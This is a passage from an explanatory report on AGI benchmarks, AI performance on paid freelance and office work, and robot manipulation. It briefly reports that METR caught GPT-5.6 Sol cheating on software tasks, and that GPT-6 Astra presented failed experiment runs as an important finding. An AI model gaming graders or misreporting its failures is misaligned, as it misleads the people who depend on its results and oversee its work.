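with a cap slightly above 1. Internal reasoning doesn't count as a move. If the person needs 10 moves and the machine 20, the machine earns 25%, and if it needs 100 it earns only 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. A machine that completes only the first three levels, with twice as many moves as the person, therefore earns 6/15 × 1/4 = 10%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautions that this scale is not the one behind the figure of 100% for humans. A person who failed to finish a game would also score below 100% on it, so the average of all the human testers must be lower than that.

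The squared formula penalises blind search. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which moves changed the picture and trying as many of them as it could. Like the short program that scored an average IQ, it got a respectable score without anything like general intelligence.

At the release in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found no improvement in the next two models it tested, but scores then rose quickly:

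| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The difference between the columns comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools or memory. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for such features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the test.

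TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred setup with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the standard setup.

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies, but there is a good case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and would presumably have done worse if they had forgotten everything except their notes. However, ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

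ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra kept compact notes in its own notation, recording where the player was, what each control did and which moves should come next. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't plan.

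Astra used its moves efficiently but was expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

It is uncertain how new the games were to the models. A model is unlikely to succeed by memorising answers, because the private ARC games deliberately differ from the public ones. But the games' format had been public for months before Opus 5 and Astra came out, and a developer could have built thousands of similar games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on Opus 5 with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks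 this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. The check isn't direct evidence about Astra, but a similar check on Astra would help.

Tests of general intelligence can overstate or understate a model's abilities. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to cues from the people around it. Similarly, a model trained on games like those in the test could seem more adaptable than it is. But a model can also seem less capable than it is if the test harness discards its reasoning.

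ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Much of what people pay for is less well defined. A wedding planner, for example, has to find out what the couple want, and they may change their minds in the week before the wedding.

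### Other proposed tests

AGI Society's comparison measures Astra against a much longer list of tests. It stresses that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and that many proposed tests have not been run on Astra. For both the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

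| Test | What the machine must do | What is known about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass for a person in written conversation | Evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace test | Create something its designers can't explain | Evidence comes from earlier GPT models |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games efficiently | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6%, according to OpenAI |
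| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Astra would need a robot body |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs people are ordinarily paid to do | Benchmarks cover only some of the tasks in those jobs |
| Marcus-Brundage tasks | Complete at least eight of ten difficult tasks | Relevant evidence on at least two, but no overall pass |

The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to find the kitchen, recognise an unfamiliar coffee maker and handle the cups without breaking them. It tests software and a robot together, so a score on a text test can't replace it. The employment test, by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, comes closest to the claim that AI could supply everything people demand. It can also measure partial success, as the share of jobs machines can do.

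The Marcus-Brundage tasks come from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results are encouraging for this task. Another is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. OpenAI says Astra did this for a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

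Three of the ten tasks in the Marcus-Brundage test require books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A pass takes eight tasks, so a machine must do at least one of these three. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. It also says that Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, moved the debate to these tasks when he answered Huang. The objection seems fair if the tasks are meant to mark the human level, because very few people could pass. A machine could fail the test and still do most office jobs.

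### Disputes about words and disputes about fact

One simple way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about the word "AGI" is to ask what people would still dispute if they couldn't use the term. Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably agree that the chatbots of 2023 could attempt an enormous range of tasks and had needed an enormous amount of text to learn how. They disagree mainly about whether such a system should be called AGI. People also choose what the term means when they decide whether AGI needs a body, or whether it must match an ordinary adult or an expert, and no experiment can settle those choices.

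Requiring one system to do everything is also a choice. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof and that Astra only formalised and checked it. AGI Society rightly objects to crediting Astra with the abilities of both. But a thousand different systems sharing the work could supply what people buy just as well as one system could.

Other disagreements would remain. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Anyone with access to Astra can look for examples by comparing it with a child of that age on simple tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect performance to drop when conditions change modestly, and researchers can test this by altering familiar tasks or writing new ones in private.

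Researchers could also test whether a system can learn on the job. They could give it a month of office work, without retraining it or rewriting its instructions, and check whether it makes fewer mistakes in the fourth week than in the first. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a much shorter period. Most people finish a game or give up within ten minutes, and what they learn in one game is of little use in the next.

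## How well do test scores predict success at paid work?

Researchers can give the newest AI systems work that somebody has already paid a person to do, and check whether a customer would accept the result, whether or not those systems count as AGI. These trials provide direct evidence about one step in the argument from IQ, the step from high general ability to competence at paid mental work. Systems with better scores on general benchmarks tend to do better work, but the scores are a poor guide to how much of that work is good enough to use.

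### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a collection of 240 freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI put together. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of their features. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took over 100 hours.

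Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, such as local photography, and work that needs contact with the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that a judge can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and lean towards design, video, audio and architecture. Leaving out tutoring and project management probably raises AI's score on the index, but leaving out back-end programming probably lowers it, because that is among the things language models do best.

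An AI system receives the brief and the files, works without further help, and submits its work. Three people compare this with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether it passes. To pass, it must meet the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version did, and a reasonable client would have to accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. A second freelancer would presumably score below 100% too, since judges would sometimes prefer the original.

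The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The team also audited every piece of AI work that the judges had passed, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, accounting for $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients had paid, or 1.2%. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports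 and interactive charts.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By July 2026 the best rate had risen more than sixfold, as Import AI (2026) noted. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a rate of 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That rate covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges had seen the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The developers have since changed the figure to 15.8%. The table lists some of the systems' scores from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard and the number of projects each rate implies.

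| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.67% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08% | 5 |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80% | 38 |

The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the best systems now available may well do better. It also gives no margins of error, but Fable 5's 38 successes in 240 imply a rough 95% interval of 11% to 21%.

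Part of the rise may be due to better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the first systems had one hour per project, a budget of $30, and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the new setup. Each of the three newest models in the table had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics chip when a project needed one. A second AI agent inspected the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5.

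A longer time limit and more software can't explain most of the increase, because Opus 4.5 already had both and passed only nine projects. The critic and the larger budgets are harder to rule out, because that would require testing an older model in the new harness. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both worked with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the money, but it also costs more per token, so its budget bought less than three times as much work. Most of the rise from 8.3% to 15.8% probably came from the model.

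The budget also matters for the supply reading, which requires machines to do the work for less than people charge. If Fable 5 had spent $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. The real cost was lower because most projects used less than the full budget, but a client would also have to pay somebody to check which projects had succeeded. The developers' measure of savings, autoflation, uses the AI's cost for projects where the AI succeeds for less than the freelancer's price, and the freelancer's price for all others. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking.

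Fable 5's failures are closer to professional work than the failures of 2025 were. When asked to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, it produced a convincing picture, but the prongs looked crude on closer inspection. The Center for AI Safety shows Fable 5's work on three projects and judges that no client would accept any of them as finished.

### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

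OpenAI's test of paid work, GDPval, gives far more favourable results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid occupations in which most tasks are done on a computer, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list. Other experts in the same occupation then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and may call a tie.

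In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74%, including 60% that it won outright.

Brand and Burnham compare the best scores as of February 2026 on GDPval, the RLI and a third test, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, video and audio | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 44 office occupations |
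| Where the tasks came from | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them to be hard for models | Experts wrote them |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only what is needed |
| Judge | People | An AI system with a rubric | People |
| Best score | 4% | 30% | 74% |

Task length alone can't explain these differences, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but only the middle score. The type of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks call for research and writing and usually produce office documents, whereas an RLI project might produce a 3D model or a film. Models are still much better with text than with pictures and sound. A model working on the RLI may also depend on a separate program to generate video, and any faults in that program then affect the finished work.

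Another reason is that the GDPval tasks come with full instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out cases where a model must build up context or improve its work over several drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find a figure in the files or what format the client expected. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Employees have to do this every day, usually without anyone who knows exactly what is missing. RLI briefs are also self-contained, so this can't explain the gap between the two tests, but it suggests that GDPval scores overstate how well a model would do in an ordinary office.

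GDPval's grading is also noisier. Expert graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a model can win or lose some comparisons because of a grader's taste. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. Most often, they judged its work usable but worse than the professional's. In 3% of the ratings, they judged it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

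A score of 74% therefore means that a grader who compares two pieces of work will usually find the model's at least as good as the other. It doesn't mean that the model can do 74% of the job, because the score excludes meetings, phone calls and any task that depends on a company's private software or on unwritten knowledge.

### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try first. If the model takes M minutes, the expert takes R minutes to review its work, and the work is good enough with probability w, then the expected time is

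T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109, H was 404 and w was 0.39. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A model that works 90 times as fast as the expert therefore makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

The time experts spend checking limits how much a better model can speed them up. If GPT-5's work had always been good enough, the expert would still have spent 109 minutes reviewing each task and would have become about 3.6 times as fast. A larger gain would require a quicker way to check, or trusting the model without checking. The supply reading therefore depends as much on how much people must check as on how well the model works. The formula also leaves out the damage from mistakes that the expert misses.

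### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch, the research institute behind the Capabilities Index, has tested AI systems on its own staff's work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, chose three tasks that he expected to be hard for AI, partly because they needed long planning or good taste (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). The systems failed all three, but he forecast that they would succeed by the end of the decade.

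*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger attempt in October. Hong and colleagues gave six leading models tasks that Epoch does regularly, in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded them against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

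The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. In a pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow, but the graphic it designed contained far too much information, whereas Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple chart.

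Meeting 65% of the requirements is different from doing 65% of the jobs. Suppose two models each attempt 20 tasks. One does 13 of them perfectly and fails completely on the other seven, while the other meets 65% of the requirements on every task. Both average 65%, but only the first could take over any of the tasks. Hong and colleagues found something close to the second pattern, since they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. A report with correct spelling, tidy tables and a false conclusion could meet most of a rubric and still be useless.

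The average also leaves out the clearest success, a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the average on the remaining tasks can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

### Does the order of the models carry over?

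If general ability transfers to paid work, models that do better on general benchmarks should also do better on the RLI. Within Anthropic's Claude family, they do. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were released in that order, and each has a higher automation rate than the one before. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 also beat Opus 4.8 by more than 7% on Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions.

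Google's Gemini 3 Pro is the best-known exception. It set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in November 2025, yet it passed only three RLI projects, fewer than the older GPT-5 (four) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (five). Those gaps could easily be luck, though The Decoder concludes that progress doesn't follow release dates neatly. Opus 4.5, released the same month as Gemini 3 Pro, passed nine. Two equally good models would differ by six or more projects about one time in seven, so this gap is only a hint that Gemini's general ability didn't carry over to RLI projects.

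The order of the three newest models on the index depends more clearly on what counts toward a test's score. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores from a programming test by the company Snorkel. Unlike the basic score, the stricter one includes ratings of taste and design preferences.

| Test | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic score | 46.5% | 39.8% | 56.8% |
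| Senior SWE-Bench, with quality judged | 29.1% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic score but last on the other two. About 63% of Fable 5's basic solutions also met the stricter standard, compared with only 28% of GPT-5.5's. A customer who has to maintain a program for years might reasonably prefer Fable 5 despite its lower basic score. However, this comparison covers only three models on a vendor's own benchmark, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 score almost the same on another test of AI agents, Agents' Last Exam (22.8% and 23.8%).

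How testers count refusals can also change a model's ranking. Fable 5 sometimes declines scientific questions that its safeguards flag as risky. When an older Claude model answered these in its place, Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 56% and fell to 94th place when the testers counted refusals as failures. A chemist paying for answers needs the second figure, though a researcher studying the safeguards might want the first.

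More recent results fit the general indices better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on Artificial Analysis (2026)'s general index in September and on Epoch's office tasks a month later. When the gap between two models is large, general scores seem to be a reasonable guide to which will do better work, but they don't show how much of the work will pass. Fable 5 correctly answered 53% of Humanity's Last Exam, which hardly any person could do, but failed 84% of projects that ordinary freelancers had completed.

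### Easy to grade, hard to judge

One cause of the gap is how developers choose benchmark tasks. A test is cheap to run if a computer can compare each answer with a key or check that a program works. Developers can also train models on such tasks, because they can reward correct answers automatically. So models get the most practice at the kinds of work that benchmarks cover best. There is no answer key for an advertisement meant to make viewers trust a tree surgeon. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for their projects, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

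Automatic grading can also reward cheating, even though a program that merely tricks the grader would be worthless to a customer. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

One might hope that AI systems could replace the human judges and make realistic tests cheaper. Center for AI Safety built such a judge, an agent that opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted how strict it was until it passed about 3% of the work from four earlier models, as people had. Then they tried it on newer ones:

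| Model | Human judges passed | AI judge passed | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge passed, even if the judge passed everything people accepted. For Opus 4.8 the share was at least 56%, so a client who relied on this judge would mostly have received bad work from either model.

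In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge can notice this only by opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the shapes, and current agents are weak at using such programs. An AI judge therefore tends to miss the same faults as the AI system that did the work. However, the AI judge ranked the AI systems in nearly the same order as the human results did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could still help a developer tell whether a new version is better than the last.

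### Long chains of steps

Many paid projects consist of a long series of steps, any of which can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs p = 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. That would cut its errors tenfold, from one in 100 steps to about one in 1,000, but would hardly change its score on a benchmark of single steps.

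Signal65, an industry analyst, measured a milder case, in which the best model it tested completed 98.6% of single jobs but only about 90% of five-step workflows for IT staff. If each step succeeded 98.6% of the time, all five would succeed 93% of the time. Failures to retrieve the right information account for the rest of the drop. Even at 98.6%, a company that runs 10,000 single jobs a month has to find and repair about 140 failures.

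People make mistakes too, and they finish long projects because they notice and fix most of them. Suppose the system checks each step, catches a share c of its errors, and then gets one more try with the same 99% chance of success. The probability of getting through a step rises to

p + (1 − p) × c × p.

| Share of errors caught | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.00% | 37% |
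| 50% | 99.50% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 98% |

Catching 90% of errors therefore helps about as much as making 90% fewer. This is presumably why the critic helped on the RLI. However, the table assumes that the second try is independent of the first. If a model misinterprets the client's request, it will probably make the same mistake again, and a critic based on the same model may make it too. Astra's pilot experiment went wrong in this way when Astra interpreted the missing answers as a discovery, though they were an obvious sign of trouble.

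METR has measured how AI models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It uses mostly software tasks and measures their length by how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon, defined the same way. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. A business that needs 80% success would have to give the model much shorter tasks than one that can accept 50%.

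These figures don't fit the simple model of independent steps. If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute, a system with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, because 0.5^(93/289) is about 0.8, but the measured figure is less than a third of that. Opus 4.5 evidently failed at some short tasks and succeeded at some long ones, so length can't be the only thing that makes a task hard. The estimates are rough, and METR says that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. The longest horizons reached that level in the spring of 2026, so the measure is now least precise for the best models, where it would be most useful.

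On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects take people longer. Models fail at some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but can finish digital artwork in minutes that would take a professional hours. On GDPval, by contrast, scores fall steadily as tasks get longer, perhaps because its tasks are more alike. A time horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence about how long a project an AI system could complete in another trade.

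### How quickly the results are changing

The low scores on paid work are rising fast. The best automation rate on the RLI rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months, and the best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74% in about half a year. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects, Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual formula for Elo, the rating system used in chess, a 90-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

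The automation rate can't keep multiplying by six because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success have no such limit. They rose about sevenfold, from 1:39 to roughly 1:5, and another such rise would bring the rate to about 58% by the spring of 2027. This extrapolation rests on two points and attributes improvements in the harness to the model, so it only illustrates how soon a low score could become high. The projects are also fixed, while OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* finds that clients are already changing what they ask freelancers to do.

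A model's success rate on whole projects can also rise quite suddenly. If a client insists on ten requirements and the model has an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it completes 11% of such projects. At 90% it completes 35%, at 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The client therefore doesn't see much of the early progress, because they reject a project with one serious fault as well as a project with four. Models can already complete Epoch's chart-making task, while Epoch's designers still do the more demanding graphics.

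## Why is handling objects still hard for machines, and how well do they do it?

The freelance projects and office tasks in these trials all take place on a computer. Plumbers, nurses and hotel cleaners spend most of their working day handling things or people, a skill that IQ tests never measured. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests", but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

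Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large parts of the brain for these tasks, so they feel effortless to us. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we find it hard because we haven't yet evolved to do it well. If he is right, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine to do it.

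Critics reply that the pattern may partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to study. Researchers ignore tasks that are trivial for both people and machines, and mostly avoid tasks that neither can do. The remaining tasks are bound to include many that are easy for one and hard for the other, and nobody has drawn a random sample of tasks to measure how strong the pattern is. The evolutionary explanation also fits some cases badly. Vision is much older than language, yet computers could recognise objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation. Both advances came when researchers had huge numbers of examples and enough computing power to learn from them. If handling objects follows the same course, the main obstacle is a shortage of data, which more spending can probably fix.

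### A sprint and a basket of laundry

A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Some reports give a time of 8.86 seconds, which comes from an earlier round. Both times are well under Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58 seconds. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports that the robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell over. Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone, but he thought the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recover from mistakes and carry on working.

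In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the roboticist Wai-keung Fung writes that no robot system can yet reliably handle the whole laundry process, from carrying the basket to ironing. Fung contrasts laundry with a running track, which is predictable and has a fixed finish line. A shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve hidden under another garment, and when the robot lifts one corner, the rest of the shirt moves.

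Understanding AI (2026) quotes a robotics executive, Brian Machado, on why dancing is simpler for a robot than most other tasks: "the floor doesn't do anything." Most useful physical work involves objects that move or change shape when a robot touches them.

### What happens at the moment of contact

Handling objects takes more precision than moving around. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but an error that large would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) give this as one reason why most robots that handle objects are still in the lab, while robots that only move around already deliver food and inspect pipelines commercially.

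Contact turns small position errors into large forces. Suppose a gripper and a table together behave like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. If the gripper is aimed one millimetre too low, it presses on the table with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and at five millimetres the force rises to 50 newtons.

Even a perfectly placed gripper has to press with the right force. When two fingers hold a cup from opposite sides, friction keeps it from falling only if

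2μN ≥ mg,

where N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction (a measure of how well the surfaces grip each other), m is the cup's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a paper cup of coffee with a mass of 0.3 kilograms, which collapses if each finger presses with more than 6 newtons. If the cup is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons, so any force between 2.9 and 6 works. If the cup is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger would need 7.4 newtons, and the cup collapses before the grip is firm enough. A person feels the cup begin to slip and puts a hand underneath. A camera may show that the cup is wet, but it doesn't measure how slippery it is or how hard the fingers are pressing.

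Soft objects are even harder to predict. Six numbers describe where a rigid box is and which way it faces. A simulation that represents a shirt as a net of 1,000 points uses 3,000 numbers, and they all change as the fabric folds. Touch would help, but Fung notes that some robots have sensitive fingers while others rely mainly on cameras.

Engineers can give robots practice in simulation, which is cheap and breaks nothing, but they have to guess the friction and stiffness of everything the robot touches. They often vary these values at random so that the robot learns to cope with a range of them. Rivière and Denain find that this practice carries over to reality more reliably for moving around than for handling objects. But even walking can go wrong in a new place. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost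 every surface but failed on an unusually rough, high-friction carpet.

### From a camera image to a motor command

Most leading companies now rely on large neural networks to handle objects, and many use a design called a vision-language-action model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* traces this design to Google's work in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to divide jobs such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", but other software had to make the movements. Google's PaLM-E, announced in March 2023, could understand images and write commands such as "move the blue block to the left", but it couldn't control a robot directly either. Later that year, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, produced the movements itself.

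Suppose someone tells a robot with such a model to put a cup on a plate:

1. Cameras on the robot take pictures. The software cuts each picture into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers.
2. The software converts the words of the instruction into similar lists, and often adds the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. A neural network combines all these lists. It already has some idea of what cups and plates look like because it first learned from text and images.
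4. The network produces another row of numbers, which might mean "move the gripper two centimetres forward and one down, turn it five degrees and keep it open".
5. Conventional control software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and drives the motors until the joints reach them.
6. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 numbered steps and produced a step number the way a language model produces the next word. If the range runs from five centimetres back to five centimetres forward, each step is about 0.4 millimetres, and "two centimetres forward" is step 179.

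The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips and gave only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks. π0, the first model from the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, is much smaller, with 3.3 billion parameters, and takes 73 milliseconds to plan a second of movement. Planning in chunks like this makes the motion smoother, but a robot that completes a chunk before taking new pictures can't react if a cup starts to slip halfway through.

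The training examples come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and every movement. In the simplest version of training, the computer adjusts the network to make the average of

(a − f(o, w))²

as small as possible, where o is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded, w is the instruction, a is the movement the operator made, and f(o, w) is the movement the network predicts.

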